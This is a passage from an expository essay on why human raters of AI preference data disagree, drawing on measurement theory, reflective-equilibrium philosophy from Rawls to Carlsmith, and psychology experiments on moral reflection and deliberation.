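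Groups of raters can also differ because they interpret words differently. In a collection of social media posts analyzed in *Variationist* (2024), a paper about text-analysis software, the word "gay" was more strongly associated with hateful labels from straight raters than from gay or bisexual raters. Straight raters may have treated the word itself as a sign of hate, while the other raters noticed when it was harmless. If so, the two groups could object equally to hatred of gay people and still label posts differently.

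### Finding out whether "helpful" means the same thing

In psychology, a question has measurement invariance if people who agree about the thing being measured give the same answers, whatever group they belong to. A question about helpfulness lacks it if one group tends to take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean supportive or actionable. Checking raters' consistency won't reveal this problem, as Ghafouri and colleagues stress.

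A standard way to look for it is to test for differential item functioning, which means comparing how groups answer one question after matching them on others. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus shows what kind of data this takes. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), 11,143 raters answered ten questions about comments from social media, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it supported genocide. The corpus contains 50,070 comments. As *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) explains, its creators used a Rasch model to separate how severe a comment is from how lenient the rater is. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version is

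P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d − a)),

where s is the severity of the comment, a is the rater's leniency, and d is how much it takes for that question to get a "yes". This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Differential item functioning means that d differs between groups. Suppose d is the same in two groups for nine of the questions, but for "Is this hateful?" it is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. When s − a = 0, raters in the first group will say "yes" 50% of the time and those in the second 27%. General strictness can't explain the gap, because the model already adjusts for it and d is the same in both groups for the other nine questions.

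To test "helpful" in this way, researchers could show raters several answers to the daughter wondering about a care home. They would ask how informative, supportive, actionable and helpful each answer is, then compare raters from two groups who gave an answer the same scores on the first three questions. If one group finds the supportive answers more helpful and the other finds the informative ones more helpful, the two groups use the word differently.

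This would show where the disagreement lies but not fully explain it. The groups might understand "helpful" differently, or they might understand it the same way but disagree about whether comfort or information matters more to someone in the daughter's position, which would be a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues treat different readings of "helpful" as a fault in the question, but elsewhere they say that people weigh the trade-offs within helpfulness differently because of their values. One way to tell the two apart is to define the word and ask again. If the raters now agree, they had understood the word differently. If they accept the definition but still object to what the model told the daughter, they disagree about more than the word's meaning.

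*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested ratings of hate speech for invariance and found that response patterns differed with raters' age and personality. But it tested for "strict" invariance, which also requires answers to be equally scattered in every group, so a failure may only mean that one group answers less consistently. The paper says that the patterns don't directly show how raters' beliefs about hate speech differ.

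### Three raters per post

Most datasets have too few raters per item for any of these tests. In HateXplain, three people labeled each of 20,148 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) argue in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that much of the disagreement in this dataset reflects different thresholds for where hatred begins. Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive". One rater dissented on 68% of posts with an "offensive" majority, compared with 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal".

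Careless raters could produce the same pattern. "Offensive" lies between normal and hateful, so a rater who slightly misjudges an offensive post can err toward either label. On the remaining 57% of the disputed posts, at least one rater called the post normal, so raters disagreed about more than the line between hatred and offense.

Better evidence comes from the words that raters highlighted to justify their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive. For each pair, they divided the number of words both raters highlighted by the number that at least one of them highlighted. The result was above one half for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had evidently read the same passage and noticed the same things, so skimming is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.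 They may still have had different ideas of what "hate speech" means, or have been unsure where to draw the line and might have chosen a different label on another day.

Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three raters per post can't separate real differences in threshold from noise, since the dissenter may have misread the post. Three raters also reveal very little about how common a view is. If 10% of potential raters would reject the majority label, a group of three will contain exactly one dissenter 24% of the time. If half would reject it, that figure rises only to 37.5%. HateXplain doesn't record raters' backgrounds either, so nobody can check whether the dissenters have anything in common.

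It does, however, identify which rater gave which label, and 106 raters labeled at least 50 posts each in the training data. That may be enough to see whether the same people consistently label posts as hateful more readily than other raters do. More raters per post would help measure how opinion is divided. With the 104 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues kept for DICES-350, the margin of error on an even split is about 10 percentage points. But each rater judged each conversation only once, so even this dataset can't show how many would have given the same verdict again.

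## Would ideal reflection bring people to agree?

A dataset with hundreds of raters per question, each asked several times, would still show only what people think now, not which of their differences would remain after reflection. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people who knew the facts and reasoned well would come to agree on moral questions. Researchers can use these arguments to decide what to look for in experiments. The arguments also suggest that there may be no single answer to what a rater would think after reflection.

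### Judgments, principles and background theories

The standard account of moral reflection comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed testing moral principles against the judgments that competent people make about particular cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he developed this into the method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgments, those she makes calmly and attentively, knowing the relevant facts and having no personal stake. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever convinces her less, and she continues until her principles and judgments all fit together.

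Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that philosophers use reflective equilibrium far more often than they mention it. Someone who drops a principle because of a counterexample is fitting principles to judgments, and someone who keeps the principle and gives up the conflicting judgment is fitting judgments to principles.

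In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments, making only small corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on subjects such as psychology, economics and personal identity. In 1979, Norman Daniels described the wide version as a fit between judgments, principles and background theories, any of which may change. He added that the background theories need support from something other than the judgments that the principles were meant to explain. Otherwise, the person would be counting the same judgments twice.

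Nobody finishes this process, and Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle and every argument for each one. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) acknowledge in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* that there is also no formula for carrying it out.

### A rater and a white lie

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a note telling her aunt that she loves a scarf she actually dislikes. The chatbot could write the note, or it could decline to write anything untrue and offer a note thanking the aunt for the hours she spent knitting. A rater comparing these two responses prefers the refusal, but also accepts the principle that a lie is permissible if it spares someone's feelings and harms nobody.

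The principle is about telling a lie and the judgment is about a chatbot helping with one, so these two beliefs conflict only if the rater also believes that it is fine to help with anything that is fine to do. Once she notices this third belief, she can resolve the conflict by revising any of the three.

She might give up the judgment. She imagines a friend asking for help with the same note and realizes that she would gladly write it. She decides that her objection was a reaction to the word "lie", and she now prefers the answer that helps.

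The rater might revise the principle instead. She imagines an aunt who finds out and says she would rather have known. The lie did no damage, but the rater still thinks the niece wronged her aunt. So she narrows the principle to lies the deceived person wouldn't mind. Whether the chatbot should write the note now depends on whether the aunt would mind, and the rater may prefer a third answer that asks about her.

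Or she might give up the belief that links the two. One niece's white lie has little effect on anyone else, she reasons, but a chatbot that writes such notes for millions of people could make every thank-you note suspect. This background theory about trust lets her keep both the judgment and the principle. Under Daniels's restriction, though, the theory adds no support if she believes it only because she dislikes chatbots helping with lies. She needs separate evidence, such as whether people trust personal notes less when they know many senders use AI. If they don't, she has to reconsider.

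Reflection can create disagreement as well as remove it. A second rater could start with the same beliefs, give up the judgment, and end up wanting the note written. The two raters would have given the same label before reflecting and opposite labels afterwards. If they now differ only about the effect on trust, evidence could bring them back into agreement. If they differ about whether a lie can wrong someone who never discovers it, they may have a lasting difference in values that their original labels did not show.

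### Are preference labels considered judgments?

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that AI developers have come close to this method without intending to. Brophy compares the raw text a model first learns from to people's unfiltered moral reactions, RLHF preference data to their considered judgments, and the trained model's patterns of behavior to principles. In this comparison, written rules and general knowledge serve as background theories, and repeated rounds of training and testing are the search for equilibrium.

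Preference labels seldom meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, though:

| Condition | A typical preference label |
|---|---|
| The person knows the relevant facts | The rater sees a prompt and some answers, and usually knows nothing else about the user |
| She is attentive and calm | In the mouse-tracking study, raters tended to skip the later parts of answers |
| She has no personal stake | A rater who fears exclusion for disagreeing with others has a reason to guess the majority view |
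| She is trying to decide what is right | The instructions may ask only which answer is more helpful |
| She is confident | Many datasets force a choice, and slight preferences often changed in a small retest |

In 1951 Rawls also required that the judgment not come from consciously applying a principle. Raters who follow a developer's guidelines on harmful content are consciously applying principles, so their labels can't serve as independent evidence for those guidelines.

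Rawls's 1951 list also required that competent judges at other times and places have made the same judgment about similar cases. By that standard, a judgment on which competent people permanently disagree could never count as considered. Rawls left this requirement out of his 1971 conditions, and anyone looking for lasting differences has to leave it out too. Some developers effectively impose the same requirement. NVIDIA, for example, keeps the three closest judgments per item, so it would keep a hasty judgment over a careful one if other annotators shared only the hasty one.

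Joseph Raz objected to the confidence condition, arguing that if the aim is to describe someone's moral outlook, her lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to exclude it at the start. For example, a rater may firmly approve of a chatbot that obeys every instruction yet feel slightly uneasy when it helps a user humiliate a colleague, and that unease may be the best place for her to start reflecting.

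An even larger difference is that raters don't revise their judgments. A reward model's scores change to fit the labels, but nobody goes back to a rater to point out that she rejected one white lie and approved another. Pooling labels doesn't solve this either. If one rater accepts a lie and another rejects it, neither has contradicted herself, so inconsistency gives neither of them a reason to change her mind.

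Brophy recognizes several of these limits, noting that designers, not the model, do any real reflection, that companies mostly want safe behavior rather than justified moral beliefs, and that fixed written rules lack the two-way revision the method requires. Brophy also describes the material likened to considered judgments, including preference data, as "often unrefined". The proposal is more convincing as advice on how to collect better data than as a description of the data developers have.

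A closer match is a variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls public reflective equilibrium. In one form, a philosopher starts from the public's judgments about cases but does the reflecting herself and may reject some of them. A developer could treat preference data the same way, but the result would be the developer's equilibrium and would not show what the raters would think if they did the reflecting.

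### Tidying up prejudice

Judgments can pass all of Rawls's tests and still be prejudiced. Suppose a rater thinks a chatbot should be warier of a question about bank transfers if the user writes in broken English. She is calm, has nothing to gain and feels sure. When asked for her principle, she says chatbots should take more care where fraud is likely. Her judgment fits this principle, so narrow equilibrium gives her no reason to change either.

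Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think the strength of a person's moral belief shows how credible it is. If the person's initial beliefs are unreliable, making them consistent may produce only a coherent fiction.

Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In 2005, Peter Singer suggested that pushing someone repels us because our ancestors evolved in a world where people could kill only at close range, whereas switching a trolley's track is too recent an act to have shaped our emotions. He saw no moral importance in how long a way of killing has been possible, and concluded that such judgments shouldn't have a central role in moral theory.

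Defenders reply that both critics are describing narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium also requires the rater to consider whether broken English predicts fraud, how stereotypes form, and how her rule would affect honest immigrants. If she learns that broken English doesn't predict fraud, her principle no longer supports her judgment. Singer's account of the footbridge case is also a background theory, and someone who finds it convincing can give less weight to her own reaction to the case.

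Singer answered that a method able to absorb every criticism is close to empty. T. M. Scanlon, who defended the method, thought this charge largely correct but not very damaging. He argued that the method still excludes some views, such as the view that we can declare a whole class of judgments certain, or worthless, before we begin.

The defenders have shown that wide reflection can expose a prejudice, but not that it will. For that to happen, the rater has to come across the evidence, believe it, and care more about treating users fairly than about trusting her first impression. A prejudice that everyone shares may never conflict with anything she reads. Training in philosophy may not protect her either. In a 2015 study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers, even those with expertise in the topic.

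### Reasons to expect agreement

Michael Smith argued in 1994 that calling an act right implies that fully rational people would all want it done in the circumstances. Such people have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and they deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires more coherent. Smith took the agreement that moral argument has already produced as some evidence that they would agree. He accepted that they might not, in which case no act would be right in the sense we intend.

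Derek Parfit had similar hopes. In 2011 he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, as if their defenders had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He also claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. These conditions are close to the criteria for a lasting value difference, so if Parfit is right, few disagreements between raters would meet all those criteria. His claim is hard to test because its defenders can blame any remaining disagreement on an undiscovered distortion.

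A proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky requires less agreement than this. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters for the proposal, Fred wants box B.

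Harder cases require predicting how Fred would change, and Yudkowsky named three things that can go wrong with such a prediction. "Spread" means that Fred's future wishes are unpredictable, for example because they depend on chance events. "Muddle" means that his wishes conflict, as when he would complain whether or not he got what he wanted. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now. If the distance is large, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

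Yudkowsky called agreement between people's predicted wishes coherence. It depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. He also suggested requiring less consensus to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Applied to preference data, this would mean that a settled objection from a few raters could block an answer that most raters slightly preferred. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent such a rule. In the same paper, Yudkowsky said that these rules might not belong in the AI's initial design, since they could make the designers' mistakes too hard to correct.

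He did not assume that people would agree about everything. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover. If people's predicted wishes were too chaotic, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

### How far does present agreement carry?

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, prosperity and freedom are good, and many disputes that look moral are really about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that this is weak evidence that reflection would bring people to agree. Health is useful whatever else a person wants, so people can agree that it is good without sharing any ultimate values. As technology makes it easier to pursue particular goals, a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look less and less like one designed to satisfy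 a person's preferences.

People also have reasons to go along with their neighbors. The Mormon Church once defended polygamy as a religious practice. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their beliefs really did change, but the change began with outside pressure rather than reflection.

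The essay is equally cautious about moral progress. Modern people naturally think history has moved towards better values, since it has moved towards their own. Some past progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, but animals such as chickens can't protest their treatment.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten meters in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. A simple model shows why short walks reveal so little. Put moral views on a line, and suppose that each step of reflection moves a person by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. After n steps, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two people who started together is

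√(2n),

which is 1.4 after one step and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that good arguments also carry each person a tenth of the way towards a common view at every step, before the random movement. The typical gap is still 1.4 after one step, but it never grows beyond about 3.2. After a little reflection the two cases look the same, although in one of them people drift apart indefinitely and in the other they stay together. If the arguments pull two people towards different views, the gap approaches the distance between those views, however close together they began.

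The model doesn't show which case is realistic. Forethought concedes that advanced AI could help people correct factual mistakes and obvious reasoning errors, which would remove some disagreements. But people may still have different starting points and trust different ways of reflecting.

### Reasonable people who still disagree

Rawls himself came to expect lasting disagreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed what he called the burdens of judgment, which are reasons why sensible and sincere people reach different conclusions. All of them apply to the daughter's question about the care home:

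- The evidence is complex and conflicting. Some old people do better in a home and some do worse.
- People can agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently.
- Concepts such as dignity are vague and have borderline cases.
- People's experiences affect how they judge. A nurse who has treated many broken hips may see the danger differently from a man whose mother died lonely in an institution.
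- There are often moral considerations of different kinds on both sides.
- No set of institutions can make room for every value, so some have to give way.

None of these involves ignorance, selfishness or bad logic. Rawls concluded that a free society will always contain several reasonable but incompatible outlooks, a condition he called reasonable pluralism. He thought only the oppressive use of state power could keep everyone to one outlook. On that view, complete agreement among reflective people might suggest that something had gone wrong.

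He still hoped for agreement on basic political principles. In an "overlapping consensus", a Catholic, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant would each support the same liberties for their own reasons. Raters might similarly continue to disagree about the care home but agree that the chatbot's role is to explain both sides and leave the decision to the family. Some raters might reject even this, because they think treating the father's freedom as one consideration among several already wrongs him. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a single moderate answer can conceal groups with incompatible values.

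In 2009, Sharon Street went further than Rawls by defending the possibility of "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values who make no mistake about facts or logic. One example, originally Parfit's, is a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Another is a consistent version of the emperor Caligula, whose highest aim is to make others suffer. Street argued that neither man has to be wrong by his own standards, so facts and coherence alone can't bring everyone to the same values.

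Parfit thought these people would be ignoring reasons that apply to them regardless of what they want. Even if Street is right, her examples are little evidence of how much ordinary raters would disagree. Humans share an evolutionary history and many needs, and nobody has found a real person who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Raters might agree widely after reflection because they happen to have started out alike.

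Stephen Stich questioned whether people would reason in the same way. He and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people believe a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, and would accept a general rule that says so. Their rule and their judgments about cases are in equilibrium, but their reasoning is still bad. Stich later argued that people with different habits of thought could reach different equilibria, and that we have no good reason to prefer ours merely because it is ours. A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that these people would give up their rule in wide equilibrium, where they would also consider probability theory. This reply works for coins because anyone can toss them and count the results, but moral reasoning has no comparable check.

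### When the route decides the result

The arguments so far assume that each rater has one view that she would reach after ideal reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this. Someone who had all the facts would still have to decide how to weigh her intuitions against general principles, and the facts don't determine how she should do so. Her final values may also depend on which books she reads first, whom she talks to and which experiences she has.

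Letting a person choose the method of reflection she trusts most may not settle which method to use, because she may be torn between methods or might choose differently after thinking more. Letting her fully reflective self choose is circular, because the method is supposed to determine who that self is. Asking whether she would approve of the method after using it is too easy a test, since successful brainwashing would pass it. Carlsmith allows that many methods might still lead to similar conclusions, and that she would be mistaken to hold some values because almost none of her possible reflective selves would hold them.

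When people reflect with an AI's help, the steps they take have more influence on what they conclude. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems. It describes research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. If a chatbot leads a rater through the scarf case and asks for a provisional answer halfway through, that answer may influence her final one.

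An experiment could measure some of this dependence. Suppose researchers randomly divide raters into two groups and show both the same arguments about the scarf note, but in opposite orders. Afterwards, 60% of one group and 45% of the other want the chatbot to write the note. Ignoring sampling error, at least 15% of the raters would have reached a different verdict if they had read the arguments in the other order. As with wording effects, the true share could be much larger, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. When two people still disagree after reading the arguments, some of their disagreement may therefore come from the order they read them in rather than from the values they started with.

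Scanlon suggested how two people might trace the source of a disagreement that survives reflection. They can ask whether they started with different judgments, revised them differently or considered different principles. At each point where they differed, they can ask whether one of them now thinks the other decided better. If the raters in the scarf case find that only one of them imagined the aunt who would rather have known, the other can consider her too. If both have considered everything and neither sees an error, Scanlon would accept that two conflicting views can be equally justified.

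### What the theories predict for raters

The philosophical positions mostly concern ideal conditions, so an experiment lasting an hour or a week cannot refute them. But they lead to different expectations about what would happen as raters learned more and thought longer.

| Position | What raters would do as they reflect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Parfit | Agree more and more, with an identifiable error behind most remaining disagreements | Careful raters stay divided and nobody can find an error |
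| Yudkowsky | Agree clearly on some questions and remain divided or unpredictable on others | Almost no question produces clear agreement |
| Rawls's later view | Keep different moral outlooks but possibly agree on rules for a system they share | Free and diverse people adopt a single outlook |
| Street | End up where their starting values lead, even without mistakes | Raters with very different starting values reach the same conclusions |
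| Stich | Sometimes disagree about what counts as good reasoning | Raters from different backgrounds accept the same corrections |
| Carlsmith | Possibly reach different conclusions by different routes | Conclusions stay the same whatever the order or method |

Partial agreement would be hard to interpret, because almost every position allows for it. Smith and Parfit would see an unfinished process, Rawls would see reasonable people reaching the limits of argument, and Street would see people whose starting values partly overlap. The cause of each remaining disagreement is therefore more informative than the overall rate of agreement. If disagreements usually disappear when someone points out a fact or an inconsistency, that favors Smith and Parfit. If raters can state each other's reasons accurately and still weigh them differently, that favors Rawls or Street.

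### Why agreement would not prove an answer right

Even if reflection brought raters to agree, they could still be wrong. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, by Daniels, presents the method as an account of justification, "as contrasted with an account of truth". A person or a group can be justified in believing something false. For a moral realist, what is right doesn't depend on what anyone would agree to. Smith ties rightness more closely to agreement, but only among fully rational people, and no panel of raters can claim to be fully rational.

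Agreement is stronger evidence that people are right when they reach it independently. Suppose that a moral question has a right answer, yes or no, and that each rater has a 70% chance of finding it by reflection. If two raters make their mistakes independently, they are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. When three raters agree, this rises to 93%. But if they all relied on the same teacher, newspaper or chatbot, and are always right or wrong together, the chance that they are right stays at 70% however many of them agree.

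Agreement can even be evidence that an answer is wrong. If a common prejudice gives each rater only a 30% chance of being right, two raters who agree are right just 16% of the time, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent. Researchers could check for this with arithmetic problems, where they know the answers. For the care home, they would first need to know the right answer, which is what they were hoping to learn from the raters' agreement.

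## What changes when people think a moral question over or argue about it?

Psychologists have tested reflection by giving people arguments, counterexamples or extra time. Political scientists have tested discussion by bringing strangers together to talk about public policy. Both often report that people changed their minds, but that doesn't mean they ended up closer together. Consider again the 100 raters who split 75 to 25 on the care-home question, with most deferring to the father and the rest putting his safety first. After they reflect or argue, at least four things could have changed:

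| Outcome | Example | What it suggests about the original disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts | Ten raters switch in each direction, so the split is still 75 to 25 | If the changes last, those 20 raters had no settled view at the start |
| Smaller spread of verdicts | Fifteen of the 25 switch, so the split becomes 90 to 10 | Some of it was not a lasting value difference, unless people gave in to pressure |
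| Greater retest consistency | The split stays at 75 to 25, but fewer raters waver when asked again | The remaining disagreement is more settled, though it may still not be about values |
| Agreement on a compromise | All 100 accept "try help at home first", but split 75 to 25 on what to do if that fails | Very little, since the disagreement is still there |

Most experiments on individual reflection measure only changed verdicts.

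### More time to think

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene published an experiment in which reflection seemed to make people more responsive to good arguments. Participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had extra time to think.

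Later researchers could not reproduce this. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two replications with Czech students, who either answered at once or had two minutes to reflect. In one, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. In the other, with 717, the strong argument had a very small effect, and time to reflect did not increase it.

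Studies of sacrificial dilemmas, where someone can save several people by causing one person's death, support the same conclusion. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 44 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers in these studies tried to increase or limit reflection, for example by setting deadlines or giving participants a second mental task. The pooled effect on verdicts was not statistically significant. Opposite changes could cancel out in this average, as with wording effects, but the results give little reason to expect raters to agree more if they had a few more minutes per item.

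What people think about may affect their moral judgments more than how long they think. In three experiments, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*) compared people who thought about their reasons with people who relied on intuition. Thinking about reasons made participants more sensitive to moral norms, regardless of how long they took, but had no reproducible effect on their sensitivity to consequences. Asking raters to justify their choices, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, might therefore shift their judgments toward moral norms as well as make the raters more careful.

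### A counterexample to a principle

People can also reflect by considering a case that conflicts with a principle they accept. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested this with the principle that people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many lives as possible. Most people agree with this principle, but most also think it would be wrong to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, which the principle appears to require.

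Participants recruited online judged a series of stories. The last story was this transplant case for one group and had no moral content for a control group. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider, and 67 people came back about six hours later to rate it again. Among those 67, the people who had read the transplant case at first agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations. At the second rating, the gap was still 0.59 standard deviations.

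In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only after the delay. Among them, a randomly chosen person from the control group would have agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time (50% would mean no effect). People had apparently revised their view before anyone asked them about it.

About two thirds of participants in both experiments did not return, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who did. More seriously, Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". Those people would have learned from the transplant case what the principle implied, without necessarily changing their values.

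On either reading, people kept their verdict about the case and lowered their opinion of the principle. Raters who do the same would make the same choices after reflecting but explain them differently. The experiment used a case on which nearly everyone already agreed, so it doesn't show whether counterexamples reduce disagreement.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the story about siblings famous. In his version, Julie and Mark sleep together once, using two forms of birth control. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues told the story to 31 students at the University of Virginia. An interviewer challenged the students' reasons for condemning the siblings, mainly by pointing out that nobody was harmed.

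*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that the share of students who thought the siblings' behavior was OK rose only from 20% to 32%, or by about four people. Many who still condemned it eventually said that they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people make moral judgments from quick feelings and look for reasons afterwards.

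Royzman and colleagues replied that most people did have reasons but had stopped stating them. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret but 25 for their relationship not suffering. The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. None of the 19 who heard the usual counterargument changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that the siblings' behavior would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out such inconsistencies, most students said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

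In a third study, the researchers looked for people who had no reason at all. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the siblings had caused no harm and also that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings, and the researchers interviewed them:

- One withdrew her verdict.
- One gave up the principle that harmless acts are not wrong.
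- One said he had only meant that society disapproves.
- One admitted the contradiction but kept both his verdict and his principle.

Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2%. The study doesn't show that dumbfounding is this rare, because most of the 53 either approved of the siblings or had a reason to condemn them. Only three people personally condemned them without a reason. One of the three persisted, but three people are too few to estimate a rate.

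As in the white-lie example, reflection created a disagreement. The first two interviewees both condemned the siblings before reflecting, but only one still did afterwards.

Later studies also found dumbfounding, but the rate depended on how researchers measured it. In interviews for *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), people admitted to having no reasons 17% of the time. The rate was high in a computer task that let people choose a bare statement that the act was wrong, but lower, at 20% and 16%, in two further studies where they had to admit to having no reason instead. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) objects that people may agree with a reason a researcher offers even though their verdict doesn't depend on it. When it excluded only people who had both agreed with the reason and mentioned it themselves, it found dumbfounding again.

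When someone keeps a verdict after dropping every reason they gave for it, the verdict is hard to classify. It may express a basic value that the person can't derive from anything else, or it may be a habit or a feeling of disgust. The interviews also show that people can stop giving a reason while still believing it. Researchers who want to know why raters disagree should therefore record the raters' reasons and also ask them what they think will happen to the people involved.

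### Philosophers and philosophy students

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that professional philosophers, who have years of practice in moral reasoning, were no less influenced than other people by how a question was presented. They gave 324 philosophers pairs of similar dilemmas in different orders. The correlation between the order and whether the philosophers judged both cases in a pair alike was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for other academics and 0.21 for people outside universities.

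Their 2015 study added time for reflection. Participants judged trolley cases and chose between programs to fight a deadly disease, with outcomes described as either lives saved or deaths. Some participants had to pause before answering, and the instructions encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The pause did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on these issues or a stable opinion from before the study.

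This gives reason to doubt that a short pause would improve retest consistency. If a rater's verdict depends on which case came first, it may change when the cases are reordered. The study did not test whether longer reflection would help.

*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students through a semester-long moral philosophy course, along with 62 students who did not take it. At the start and the end, both groups rated 14 controversial practices from 1 (wrong in most or all cases) to 7 (right in most or all cases). The researchers analyzed the 12 that the course had covered. The philosophy students changed their ratings by about a quarter of a point more than the other students did, and were more likely to switch sides.

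The course changed students' verdicts but did not bring them closer to agreement. Their views changed most on eating meat and on buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, two issues on which they had largely agreed at the start but came to disagree during the semester. Their views on abortion barely changed. Oktar and colleagues point out that students who were just copying one another would not have lost their initial consensus, and that the instructor kept his own views private.

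Students who said they had come to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who said they had come to rely more on deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more. The students had chosen the course themselves, and their new views may not have lasted beyond the semester, when the study ended. Even so, the results suggest that raters can agree on a moral question because none of them has thought about it much, and the question would then look settled in preference data.

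### Do deliberative polls bring people together?

Discussion exposes people to arguments they might not think of alone. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a representative sample of the public, typically 200 to 500 people. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts before answering the same survey again.

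*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites research by Fishkin in which about 70% of participants changed their views. But when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same six moral dilemmas a week apart, 54% reversed at least one verdict without any organized discussion. Researchers therefore can't tell how much change a discussion caused unless they also survey similar people who did not take part.

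In 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Fishkin and his colleagues found that the participants became much less polarized in their policy views and disliked the other party less.

Opinions within the discussion groups don't necessarily converge, however. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. They found only a faint tendency for group members' opinions to become more alike, and this did not happen routinely.

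These findings are compatible because parties can move closer together while individuals disagree as much as before. Suppose two parties have equal numbers of participants, and support for a policy falls from 75% to 60% in one and rises from 25% to 40% in the other. The gap between the parties shrinks from 50 points to 20, so party membership predicts people's opinions less well. But the participants as a whole are still split 50 to 50, so two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as before.

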